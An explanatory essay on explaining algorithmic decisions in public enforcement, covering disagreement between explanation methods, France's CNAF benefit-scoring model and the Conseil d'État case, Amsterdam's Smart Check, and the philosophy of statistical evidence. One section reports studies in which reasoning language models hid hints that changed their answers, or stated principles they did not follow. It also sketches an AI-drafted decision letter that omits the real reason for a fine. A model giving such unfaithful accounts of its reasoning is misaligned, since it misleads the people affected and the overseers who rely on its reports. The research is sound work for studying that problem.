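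Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simple alternative, deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on altered inputs. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, more than 90% of models whose output changes by over 1% when the features change by 5%. This guarantee does not cover boosted trees, because it assumes that the output never jumps and theirs does. The inspectorate can still check directly what its model outputs for 23 or 25 seats.

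Equally accurate models can rank late filing and staff turnover in opposite orders. If the inspectorate switches between two such models, the ranking of features in its explanations has to change to remain faithful to the model in use, unless it leaves the order of these two features open. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete in ordering every feature. Late filing could therefore move from first to second place in the noodle bar's explanation after a routine retraining, even if nothing about the restaurant had changed.

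### When two methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they usually meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them in a different order, or gave a feature's effect a different direction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

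Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the American COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic. When the researchers compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest in each sentence, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten in the same position. But on images, LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95% of their top features.

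Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The pizzeria's shares differed from row to row because each calculation answered a slightly different question. But officials often receive a single chart without being told which question it answers, and experts may not be able to help them choose. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to data scientists and researchers and asked how to resolve such conflicts, 86% of the answers either gave a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or were some form of "I don't know".

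### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

When the inspectorate's data scientists look for errors in their own model, everyone involved wants the most informative explanation. In court, the noodle bar's owner wants to show that the visit was arbitrary, and the inspectorate wants to show it was not. Bordt and colleagues call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial, and argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for the second.

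The explainer has considerable freedom, because an explanation can change with the method, the model and the comparison group. Four methods gave markedly different explanations of one income prediction. A linear regression and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) made the same diabetes prediction in 94% of cases, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who received the same prediction from both. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model of credit risk also worked for a logistic regression. In a constructed example, changing the comparison group moved almost all of the credit from one feature to another.

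The inspectorate could use that last option without lying. If it compared the noodle bar only with other small, new restaurants, size and age would get almost no credit, and the score would seem to come from the complaints and the late form. If it compared the bar with all restaurants, size and age could get a large share of the credit. A judge shown only the first chart would have no reason to suspect the second existed.

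It may also be hard to tell from an explanation whether the model is any good. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer data, where it reached 96% accuracy, and another on the same data with random labels. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

A court should therefore give little weight to an explanation that the authority chose after the dispute began, although none of this proves that any authority has manipulated one. A rule that fixed the method, its settings and the comparison group in advance would remove some of the authority's freedom, but the authority could still choose the model. Where an examiner has access to the model, Bordt and colleagues recommend testing its decisions directly. If society is unwilling to leave the authority any discretion, they see no alternative to banning opaque models and using interpretable ones.

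American lenders have faced a version of this problem for decades, because they must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. O'Shaughnessy (2023) reports in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. LIME bases its explanations on an approximate model. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule, warned that explanations of this kind might not be accurate enough.

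### Reasons that language models write

Researchers call a language model's explanation of its own output faithful if it reflects what led to that output. They can test this by planting a hint that changes the model's answer and checking whether the explanation includes the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged hints that changed their answers. These models write out a "thinking" text before the answer that the user sees. They answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, some of which appealed to the user's opinion and others to hidden data about the question. When a hint changed the answer, the rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How developers had trained a model mattered more than its size. Models acknowledged following the user's opinion in 53.9% of cases,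 a relatively low rate.

Young searched the thinking texts and the visible answers for words related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. The companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced, and in 55.4% of them only the thinking text acknowledged the hint. Searching for words is a crude test, since a model can mention a hint without reporting that it affected the answer. But the gap is large, and someone who receives a letter normally sees only the equivalent of the answer.

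Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more positive about such explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people from datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff departures, along with some moral dilemmas. Each model made a yes-or-no judgment and explained it. Five other models then predicted its answer to a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure was

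(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so they seem to contain some information that an outsider lacks. Self-explanations also help people, according to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), although how much depends on the choice of test cases.

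However, some explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. Among the models for which Mayne and colleagues list this rate, it was lowest for Gemini 3 Flash, at 5.8%. It was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, and 15.1% for the small Qwen 3 0.6B. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Only this second case revealed that the model did not follow its neutral-sounding principle.

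Language models can also write their own counterfactuals, such as "the claim would have succeeded if the form had been signed". A person can check one by making the change and submitting the case in a new session, where the earlier answer cannot influence the result. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested such counterfactuals and concluded that they were unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines what makes them more or less faithful in ten open-weight models, and whether the changes are as small as possible, since a model could flip almost any answer by rewriting the whole case.

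### Decision letters drafted by machine

None of these experiments used real decision letters, which are longer and cite law and evidence, but the results still suggest where the risks are. Suppose a language model reads the noodle bar's file, recommends a fine and drafts the letter. The file includes an inspector's remark that this owner "needs a lesson". The letter cites the fridge temperature and the hygiene rules, and every sentence is correct. If the remark changed the recommendation from a warning to a fine, the letter would omit the reason the owner would most want to challenge.

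An official who checks the letter against the file would not notice this, because the letter contains no errors. A better test is to remove the remark and rerun the case several times in new sessions, since a language model's output can vary by chance. If the recommendation changes from a fine to a warning, the remark mattered. Researchers with access to the weights could also test the model's internal steps. The supervisor should keep the thinking text if the provider makes it available, because it may mention influences that the letter omits.

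The risk is smaller if an official decides first and writes down the facts, the rule and the reasons for the sanction. The language model then only has to turn those notes into readable prose, and the official can check that it has not added or dropped a reason. If the restaurant's place on the list came from a separate scoring model, the language model has no special access to how that score was computed, so it can only repeat an explanation it has been given or make one up.

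### Which method suits which task

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a validator, a regulator and a customer need different explanations. According to research they cite, people can follow only about seven rules at a time, so a counterfactual may serve a layperson better than a technical account. In an insurance example they quote, a customer learns that driving history contributed 40% to the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Given the results of Bilodeau and colleagues, the customer could not safely infer from these percentages which change would lower the premium.

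| Method | Debugging by developers | Auditing by outsiders | Informing the person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley shares, values from all cases | Good for finding which inputs the model uses | Can miss proxies | Does not show what to change |
| Shapley shares, values from matching cases | Can credit unused inputs | Can point to proxies | Easy to mistake for the model's own rule |
| LIME | Useful for small changes near one case | Weak unless the auditor controls the settings | Depends on the range of the copies |
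| Counterfactuals | Can expose odd cutoffs | Can test whether one feature alone changes the result | Good for finding errors in the file, poor as advice |
| Repeated runs on altered files | Answers a specific question directly | Strongest option, but needs access to the model | Someone has to translate the result |
| A language model's stated reasons | Source of ideas to test | Weak evidence | Only after an official has checked them |

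*Managing explanations* is about models used by banks and insurers, but its proposals could also apply to those used by their supervisors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list familiar weaknesses of explanation methods, including inaccuracy, instability and the lack of an agreed standard for a correct explanation. They suggest that regulators demand more explanation where a model could do more harm, and require several explanation methods for complex models. Developers would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by showing how much better it performs in a range of scenarios.

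Their boldest proposal is a waiver for models that fall somewhat short of the standard for explanations but clearly and significantly outperform simpler ones. In return, the firm would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, strengthen human oversight, and be ready to switch it off quickly. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, regulators could limit use to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the calculated requirement.

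These safeguards protect against a model that performs badly, and a food inspectorate could adopt most of them. They are less useful to someone contesting one decision, because a stable and accurate model can still be wrong about a particular restaurant. A bank's customer who gets no satisfactory explanation may be able to try another bank, but the noodle bar's owner cannot choose another inspectorate. A waiver is therefore harder to defend for an inspectorate, even if its model finds more breaches.

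## Models simple enough to read: benefit checks in France and Amsterdam

The food inspectorate would not need a second program to explain its scores if its officials could read the model itself. The three-tree model that gave the noodle bar 0.40 was interpretable, meaning it was simple enough for a person to read its whole calculation. The French family-benefits agency and the city of Amsterdam have both tried using interpretable models to choose whose benefits to check.

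### The case against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). If a post-hoc explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. If it doesn't, it must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, who has no way of knowing.

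Opaque models also make mistakes in the data harder to notice. COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, can draw on more than 130 items about a person, and a typing error in one of them could change the score without anyone noticing. If the score came from a short formula, the defendant could check it by redoing the calculation.

Rudin offers a list of three rules as an alternative to COMPAS. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from a Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Readers can see that the first rule counts against a person for being a young man, and they may well object to that.

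Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs equally well. Her milder version would only require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate an interpretable one would be.

### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Rudin argues that developers don't have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, though they often assume they do. Her claim applies at least to tables with meaningful columns, such as the number of complaints about a restaurant. She expects at least one of the many equally accurate models for such data to be simple.

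*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. It compared seven kinds of interpretable model, each of which adds up separate curves for the features, with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets.

However, opaque models have since improved. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann, Müller and colleagues introduced a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. It beat the earlier methods they tested, including boosted trees, on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Many supervisors have about that many labelled cases. A benchmark average cannot show how many breaches a particular supervisor would miss with a simpler model, so Rudin's milder rule seems more useful.

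It is also unclear how much people gain from a model they can read. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, asked people to work with models for two public-policy problems. Participants could find opaque models as understandable as interpretable ones, partly because more information about a model sometimes confused them.

### How the French score works

The French family-benefits agency, CNAF, oversees local offices that pay family, housing, disability and minimum-income benefits to 13.8 million households a month. The amounts depend largely on what households declare about their income and family, and the rules are complicated, so mistakes are common. Every month a model scores each household for the risk of a large overpayment, and inspectors receive a list of files, highest scores first.

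The agency replaced the model in January 2026, and CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* describes the new one. The older model led to 166,000 checks in 2024. These made up less than 1% of all the agency's checks, most of which are automatic data comparisons, but they included 46% of the checks that inspectors carried out on site.

The developers trained the new model on 12,000 files that the agency had chosen at random and audited. The label, which CNAF calls the target, is an overpayment that totaled at least €600 and lasted at least six months. It applied to 18% of the files.

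The target leaves out underpayments to households, though they make up a quarter of the money that checks correct. The agency's reason is that only about 10% of underpayments are still uncorrected after two years, compared with 60% of overpayments. An underpaid household therefore gets no higher score for being underpaid, and nobody could discover this by reading the model's weights.

The model is a logistic regression, the same type that Chicago used for restaurants. If p is the probability that a file is in the target, then

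log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 18% means odds of 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22. Each x is 1 if a statement about the household is true and 0 if it is not, and training sets the β values. A true statement multiplies the odds by e^β, which is called its odds ratio. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, 0.5 halves them, and 1 leaves them unchanged.

France uses two formulas because it changed how people declare their income. Since March 2025 (or October 2024 in five local offices), the quarterly declarations for two major benefits have come pre-filled with data from employers and social security bodies. The formula for the months before this change has 17 variables, and the one for the months after it has 11. A household's final score is an average of the two, weighted by the number of months each covers in the past two years. From March 2027, only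 the second formula will be used.

### One household's score

Suppose a mother lives with her only child, a 20-year-old student. She earns 0.8 times the minimum wage and receives €550 a month in benefits, of which €200 is the *prime d'activité*, a supplement for low-paid workers. She stopped receiving the minimum-income benefit, known as RSA, 14 months ago. The annex to the agency's description gives these odds ratios:

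| Feature | Formula before the change | Formula after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No partner | 1 | 1 |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Child is a student | 1.5 | Not used |
| Total benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Low-pay supplement of €150 to €250 a month | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Income of 0.6 to 1 times the minimum wage | 1.1 | 1 |
| Answered the alimony question on the quarterly form | 1.9 | Not used |
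| One change in RSA entitlement in two years | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Product | 14.7 | 11.3 |

Her other features all have a ratio of 1, so her odds are about 15 times those of a reference household under the first formula and about 11 times under the second. A reference household is one whose ratios are all 1, such as a single person with no earnings who gets less than €200 a month.

The annex does not give β₀, which sets the reference household's risk, so nobody can calculate her probability from it. If that risk were 4% under both formulas, hers would be 38% under the first and 32% under the second. In September 2026, with six months before the change and 18 after it, her final score would be about 0.34. That is roughly eight times the reference household's score, even though her odds are 15 times as high under the first formula and 11 times under the second, because odds grow faster than probabilities.

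The mother could see from this table that her child counts twice in the first formula, once for being over 19 and once for being a student, and that together these more than double her odds. If the child had moved out and the agency had not recorded it, she could also see how much that mistake mattered.

The alimony ratio is 1.9 both for households that declare alimony and for those that declare none. Only households to which the question does not apply get a 1. The feature therefore seems to identify people who have to fill in the quarterly form, whatever they write about alimony. An outsider might never have noticed this in a complex model.

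### Which features the agency allowed

The agency began by removing data on earlier checks and disputes, and on how people interact with it, such as how often they log in or telephone. It decided to keep characteristics that could lead to discrimination only if benefit rules could explain a link between them and overpayments.

Sex failed this test because no benefit depends on it. The household's address also failed. Children's ages passed because a child's age affects what a family may receive. Disability benefits passed too, but the developers later dropped them because they added too little statistically. The agency excluded nationality from the start because it considered the information too sensitive, even though some benefit rules differ for foreigners.

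The rule requires a plausible explanation of how an overpayment could occur. For children over 19, the explanation is that they are more likely to have a job, and parents may forget to report when a child earns more than 55% of the minimum wage and so no longer counts as a dependant. This is a better reason to use a feature than a bare correlation with logins. But the agency did not need to show that the explanation was true, or that it accounted for the whole association.

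The developers also used correlation to choose between cutoffs of 18, 19 and 20 years. All three predicted overpayments, and they chose 19 because it correlated most strongly with the target. Part of the higher risk for households on larger benefits follows from how the agency defined the target, which is more an arithmetic explanation than a causal one. An overpayment of €600 over six months averages €100 a month, which is hard to reach for a household that receives very little.

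Of households with an RSA support plan, 30% were in the target, compared with 17% of other households. Once the formula accounts for the other features, however, having a plan slightly lowers the risk, with an odds ratio of 0.9. The agency says this is because these people are in regular contact with their local office and so make fewer mistakes. That may be right, but it goes beyond the data. Caseworkers might also draw up plans mainly for people whose circumstances are simpler in ways that the formula does not record.

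The random audits do not solve this problem, because they make the 12,000 files representative of all households but do not randomize which households have support plans or grown-up children. In October 2025, three months before the agency introduced the model, a member of its ethics committee said it would be useful to know exactly what causes overpayments. The agency replied that it was still working on this, according to CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025).

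The rule only removes features for which nobody could propose a mechanism in the benefit rules. It doesn't show that changing a remaining feature would change the risk, so the remaining mechanisms are still hypotheses. The agency could test some of them. For example, five local offices introduced the prefilled declarations five months before the rest, so analysts could compare overpayments in the two groups to see how many came from mistakes in declaring income.

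### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, 15 organisations led by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the agency's refusal to abandon scoring (case no. 498440). Ten more joined in late 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the model analyses the data of more than 32 million people each month.

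The claimants first challenged the previous model, which dates from 2018. It also used odds ratios, so an expert could have read it, but the agency refused to release the code and the French commission on access to documents upheld the refusal. The claimants had to argue from the 2010 and 2014 versions. On 15 January 2026 the agency published the code of the new model. Fifteen days later, the claimants filed a brief that discussed each of its features.

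#### Whether the score is a decision

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, the claimants' reply of December 2025, argues that the score is such a decision even though an inspector later chooses whom to check. The claimants rely on the SCHUFA judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be a decision.

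The agency's main reply is that inspectors are free to ignore the ranking. It produced figures on how many households had a check within 12 months of being scored:

| Score | Checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

The agency stresses that 37% of top scorers were not checked. The claimants stress that the chance of a check rises with the score, and object that the table combines different kinds of check and local offices with different cutoffs. They also cite the minutes of an ethics working group, CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), which record that inspectors check almost all of the files in the top 1%. Both figures can be correct if well over 1% of files score above 0.9. The score would then almost determine whether the highest-scoring households are checked,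 while inspectors would have a real choice about households with lower scores. The same minutes warn of a real risk that a court would treat the system as automated decision-making.

The parties also disagree about what a check involves. The agency wrote that a check merely means answering an inspector's requests. The claimants reply that an inspector who comes to the home can look through documents and question the neighbours. The Défenseure des droits, France's rights ombudsperson, agreed with them that a check has a significant effect.

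The agency also argues that only an administrative act can be a decision. The claimants answer, in La Quadrature du Net's January 2026 brief, *Mémoire en observations*, that EU law defines the term independently of French law. They add that if the score really had no significant influence on who gets checked, the agency could not justify processing so much personal data to produce it.

#### Whether the score discriminates

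Under French law, it is direct discrimination to put someone at a disadvantage because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, family situation or economic vulnerability. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice particularly disadvantages a protected group, unless it has a legitimate aim and is a necessary and appropriate way to achieve that aim.

The claimants cite the published ratios as evidence of direct discrimination. The new model raises the score for a partner without a job (1.3), a child over 19 (1.5 or 2.1), and benefits above €1,400 a month (1.9 or 2.9). The claimants regard these factors as measures of family situation or economic vulnerability. The agency replies that it needs this information to calculate each household's benefits. The claimants accept that use, but say it does not give the agency the right to use the same information to pick people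 for checks.

CNAF acknowledges that several features reflect a household's economic situation, but considers this unavoidable because the benefits most prone to error depend on income. The working group noted that the only alternative would be to give up targeting and choose files at random.

For indirect discrimination, the claimants mostly use the agency's own statistics on whom the 2018 model selected:

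| Group | Share of all households | Share of top 5% of scores | Share of checks the scores led to in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-parent families | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| RSA recipients | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| One adult, of foreign nationality | 8% | 21% | 23% |

According to the claimants' briefs, the agency disputes this study's reliability and says the model follows the risk of error in each benefit. It concedes that the model, by design, affects poorer households more than richer ones, though this is less true of households with no income, which have little to declare wrongly. It also argues that choosing households at random, or choosing those with the largest benefits, would simply put more pressure on other groups. The claimants reply that the state made these benefits complicated and cannot use the resulting mistakes to justify checking poor people more often.

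The Défenseure des droits sided largely with the claimants in October 2025. In the passages La Quadrature du Net quotes, she accepts that managing public money well and fighting fraud are legitimate aims, but finds the agency has not shown that checking some protected groups more often is necessary and appropriate to achieve them.

The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. They expected the written phase to close at the end of January 2026 and a hearing to follow in the spring, but no judgment appears to have been published by early December 2026.

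### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which social assistance applications to examine more closely. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave them unusually good access, including to versions of the model.

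Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine". Like the inspectorate's model, it consisted of many small trees. The difference is that each tree in such a model normally uses only one feature, so a program can add up all the trees for that feature and draw the result as a single curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

For example, an official can read from the curve for assets how much any amount adds to an applicant's score. The model used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefit applications and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which could have served as a proxy for origin.

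These omissions did not make the model fair. Its developers had trained it on past investigations, with their selective labels, rather than on the random audits used in France. When the city tested for bias, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which greatly reduced these differences in their tests.

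The city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications over three months in 2023. The bias came back in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The journalists' own analysis found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. With so few applications, only a small number of people in each group were wrongly flagged, so some of the reversal may have been due to chance.

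Smart Check also failed to achieve the city's other aims. It did not reduce the number of people flagged, and it was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating. Amsterdam abandoned it in November 2023 after spending roughly €500,000. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients in the city, had opposed it from the start because its members did not want an algorithm to treat applicants as suspects, however well it worked.

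### What reading the formulas settled

The published odds ratios show that the new French model does not directly count being a single parent. CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018* reports that the 2018 model gave single-parent families an odds ratio of 1.7, compared with 1 for couples with children. The closest feature in the new model records whether the adults work, and 98% of single parents fall into its reference category.

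Single parents still make up 43% of the top 5% of scores under the formula for the months before prefilled declarations, the same share as under the 2018 model. Under the formula for the months after, they make up 40%. Other features, such as the low-pay supplement, probably take the place of the missing one. These percentages can't be worked out from the list of ratios alone, so the agency had to score real households and count the single parents among the highest scorers.

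According to CNAF, 31% of single parents also have large overpayments, compared with 18% of all households. They account for 27% of all such overpayments but received 49% of the checks that the 2018 scores led to. This is because inspectors start at the top of the list, where the highest-risk groups are most concentrated. The working group expected single parents to receive about 50% of checks if inspectors checked 1% of households, and between 40% and 43% if they checked 5%. Single parents' share of checks therefore depends on the number of inspectors as well as on the formula.

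Amsterdam also found its model's bias by counting errors, first in old cases and then in new ones, although its officials could already read every curve in the model. They could not determine from the curves which errors to equalise. Members of the French committee pointed out that no algorithm can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so someone has to choose which definition to use.

Neither case shows how much more accurate an opaque model would have been, if at all. In tests, the new French model found more large overpayments than the 2018 model, and the agency plans to compare it with random selection and with choosing the households that receive the most money. It has not announced the comparison with an opaque model that Rudin's milder rule would call for. Even a more accurate model might not help the agency in court, because the claimants deny that efficiency alone can justify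 the scoring.

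## Whether a statistical association can justify action against someone

The French claimants' view that efficiency alone cannot justify scoring people is hardest to defend when the model is very accurate. Suppose the food inspectorate's model accurately scores 200 restaurants at 0.90, so 180 are in serious breach and 20 are not. May the inspectorate fine all 200 without visiting any?

### The gatecrasher

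Philosophers and lawyers call a similar problem the paradox of the gatecrasher, after a case that L. Jonathan Cohen described in 1977. In Blome-Tillmann's version, from *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, a rodeo's organisers count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 300 have paid. They sue John, one of the 1,000. They issued no tickets, so he cannot prove that he paid, and nobody has any other evidence about him.

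It is 70% likely that John got in without paying. British and American civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than not, yet Blome-Tillmann expects John to win. If he lost, the organisers could sue everyone else in the seats and win each time, even against the 300 who paid. Suppose instead that a police officer reports seeing John climb the fence, and such reports are right 70% of the time. A court would readily accept this evidence, although it is as likely to be wrong as the statistic.

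The restaurant case is closer to the version in Pundik's *Statistical evidence and individual litigants* (2008), where 1,000 people watch a football match but only 100 tickets were sold. Nine in ten spectators did not pay, just as nine in ten flagged restaurants are in breach. If inspectors visited restaurants with a thermometer that gave a misleading reading one time in ten, 20 of every 200 fines would also be mistaken, but fining on that evidence seems much less objectionable.

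Lewis Ross notes that psychologists have found the same reluctance in people who are not philosophers. But some people think it is a mistake, including Krauss (2022), who argues in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that such evidence can be enough for a conviction. Courts are not consistent in this reluctance. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that they accept statistics as grounds for liability when people sue over illnesses from toxic substances.

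### Evidence with a causal link to the breach

Judith Jarvis Thomson's answer is that proper evidence has a causal connection to the fact in question. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines that a taxi weaves across the road at night and forces Mrs Smith into a parked car. Six in ten of the taxis in town belong to Red Cab, but she could not see the taxi's colour. Most people are uneasy about making Red Cab pay on this evidence. Thomson describes three kinds of further evidence that would help, and each has a counterpart in a restaurant:

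| Causal link | Taxi | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| The fact causes the evidence | A witness saw a red taxi | A warm fridge makes a thermometer show 11°C |
| The evidence causes the fact | Red Cab's drivers had a drunken party that evening | The owner switches the fridge off at night to save money |
| Something else causes both | A drunk driver crashed a red taxi four blocks further on | The manager's illness delayed both the paperwork and a repair |

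Thomson accepts that a witness can be less reliable than a statistic. She values a causal link because it makes a correct verdict more than luck. Suppose Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. Alfred concludes that Bert will lose, and Bert does. Alfred had good reason to be 95% confident, but he did not know that Bert would lose. A jury that convicts someone on a 95% statistic is in the same position, and its verdict leads directly to a punishment. Thomson thinks the jury needs something that guarantees the verdict, as a causal link would. The worse a mistake would be, the surer the jury must be that it has such a guarantee.

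The last row of the table makes risk scores harder to dismiss. If an overstretched owner neglects both the paperwork and the fridge, late filing is causally linked to the breach. But an official who sees only the score does not know whether this owner was overstretched or the inspectorate's website had crashed, and someone would have to investigate this restaurant to find out.

Blome-Tillmann objects to Thomson's answer with the story of Hannah, the first person to climb the rodeo's fence. Others see her and follow, until only 300 of the 1,000 people in the seats have paid. The organisers pick Hannah at random and sue her with no evidence except that statistic. Her own act caused the statistic, yet the case against her seems no better than the case against John. Thomson could reply that this causal link is not the "appropriate" kind she requires. However, she explains "appropriate" mainly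 through examples, so it is hard to say what it rules out.

### Evidence that would have been different

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, propose a different test: whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. If John had paid, the officer would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence, and the court would not have found against him. But the statistic would have been almost the same whether he paid or not.

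Suppose a bakery is one of the 200 flagged restaurants. If its fridge were cold, a thermometer would probably show that, but the bakery's score might hardly change, because its age, its size and the date of its declaration would be the same. A score based on a temperature sensor inside the fridge would pass the test much more easily. Enoch and colleagues say the same of DNA evidence, which is statistical but would probably not have matched an innocent person. Whether statistical evidence passes the test therefore depends on what it measures.

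Enoch and colleagues then ask why sensitivity should matter to the law. They invite readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence and one that accepts statistical evidence and convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second, and they regard choosing the first as a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

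They distrust statistics for a practical reason. Suppose John is at the gate and knows that courts convict on statistics alone. If 98% of the crowd have not paid, he will lose in court even if he buys a ticket, so he may as well keep his money. The bakery's owner would face the same choice if the inspectorate fined everyone with a score of 0.90, because repairing the fridge would not prevent the fine. This is a serious defect, because the main purpose of a supervisor's fines is to get people to comply.

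In Blome-Tillmann's counterexample to the sensitivity test, Sarah is walking to the pub when she sees people climbing into a stadium and joins them. Cameras photograph her inside, and 70% of the crowd have not paid. If she had not climbed in, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. A verdict against her is therefore sensitive, but the evidence is no better than the evidence against John. Enoch and Spectre maintain in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019) that their account can deal with such counterexamples.

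Enoch and colleagues acknowledge another limit to the argument from incentives. Where a rule would not weaken anyone's incentives, they see no practical reason to reject the statistics. If the inspectorate used a new model to fine restaurants for breaches from three years ago, no owner could have taken the model into account at the time. The 20 compliant owners would still have good reason to complain, and Thomson's concern about luck explains this better than incentives do.

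### Whether suspicion needs a plausible story

Thomson and Enoch et al. write mainly about verdicts. In *Plausible Cause*, Brennan-Marquez (2017) asks what police need before they search, which is closer to selection. He imagines a "Contraband Detector" that identifies homes likely to contain illegal weapons and is right 80% of the time. It uses more than 100 variables but displays only an address. Brennan-Marquez argues that a judge should refuse a warrant on this basis, because the police must be able to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing, and the judge must be able to compare their account with the best innocent explanation.

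An explanation can be plausible in this sense without being probable, and vice versa. A lanky teenager with heart palpitations might reasonably ask a doctor about Marfan's syndrome, though only two or three people in 10,000 have it. If police had found drug production in 80% of homes that use ten times the average amount of electricity, everyone could follow the reasoning for searching another such home. But the resident might be running a computer server or cooking a great deal, and the electricity bill alone does not help a judge choose between these explanations and drug production. Brennan-Marquez would refuse a warrant based on the bill too. He requires that people know the facts, can trace them to the conclusion, and have enough detail to compare explanations. A readable model could fail the last condition.

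Brennan-Marquez argues that explanations would still matter if machines became more accurate than police officers, because judges protect other values as well as accuracy. For example, they need to know whether a program picked someone because of race, religion or membership of a political group. Officials who expect to explain themselves may also take more care. He accepts that many searches raise no such issue, but doubts that anyone can always tell in advance which ones will. According to Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, American courts have so far ruled in line with Brennan-Marquez's position. They have consistently found statistics from human analysts too general to satisfy even the most permissive standards of suspicion.

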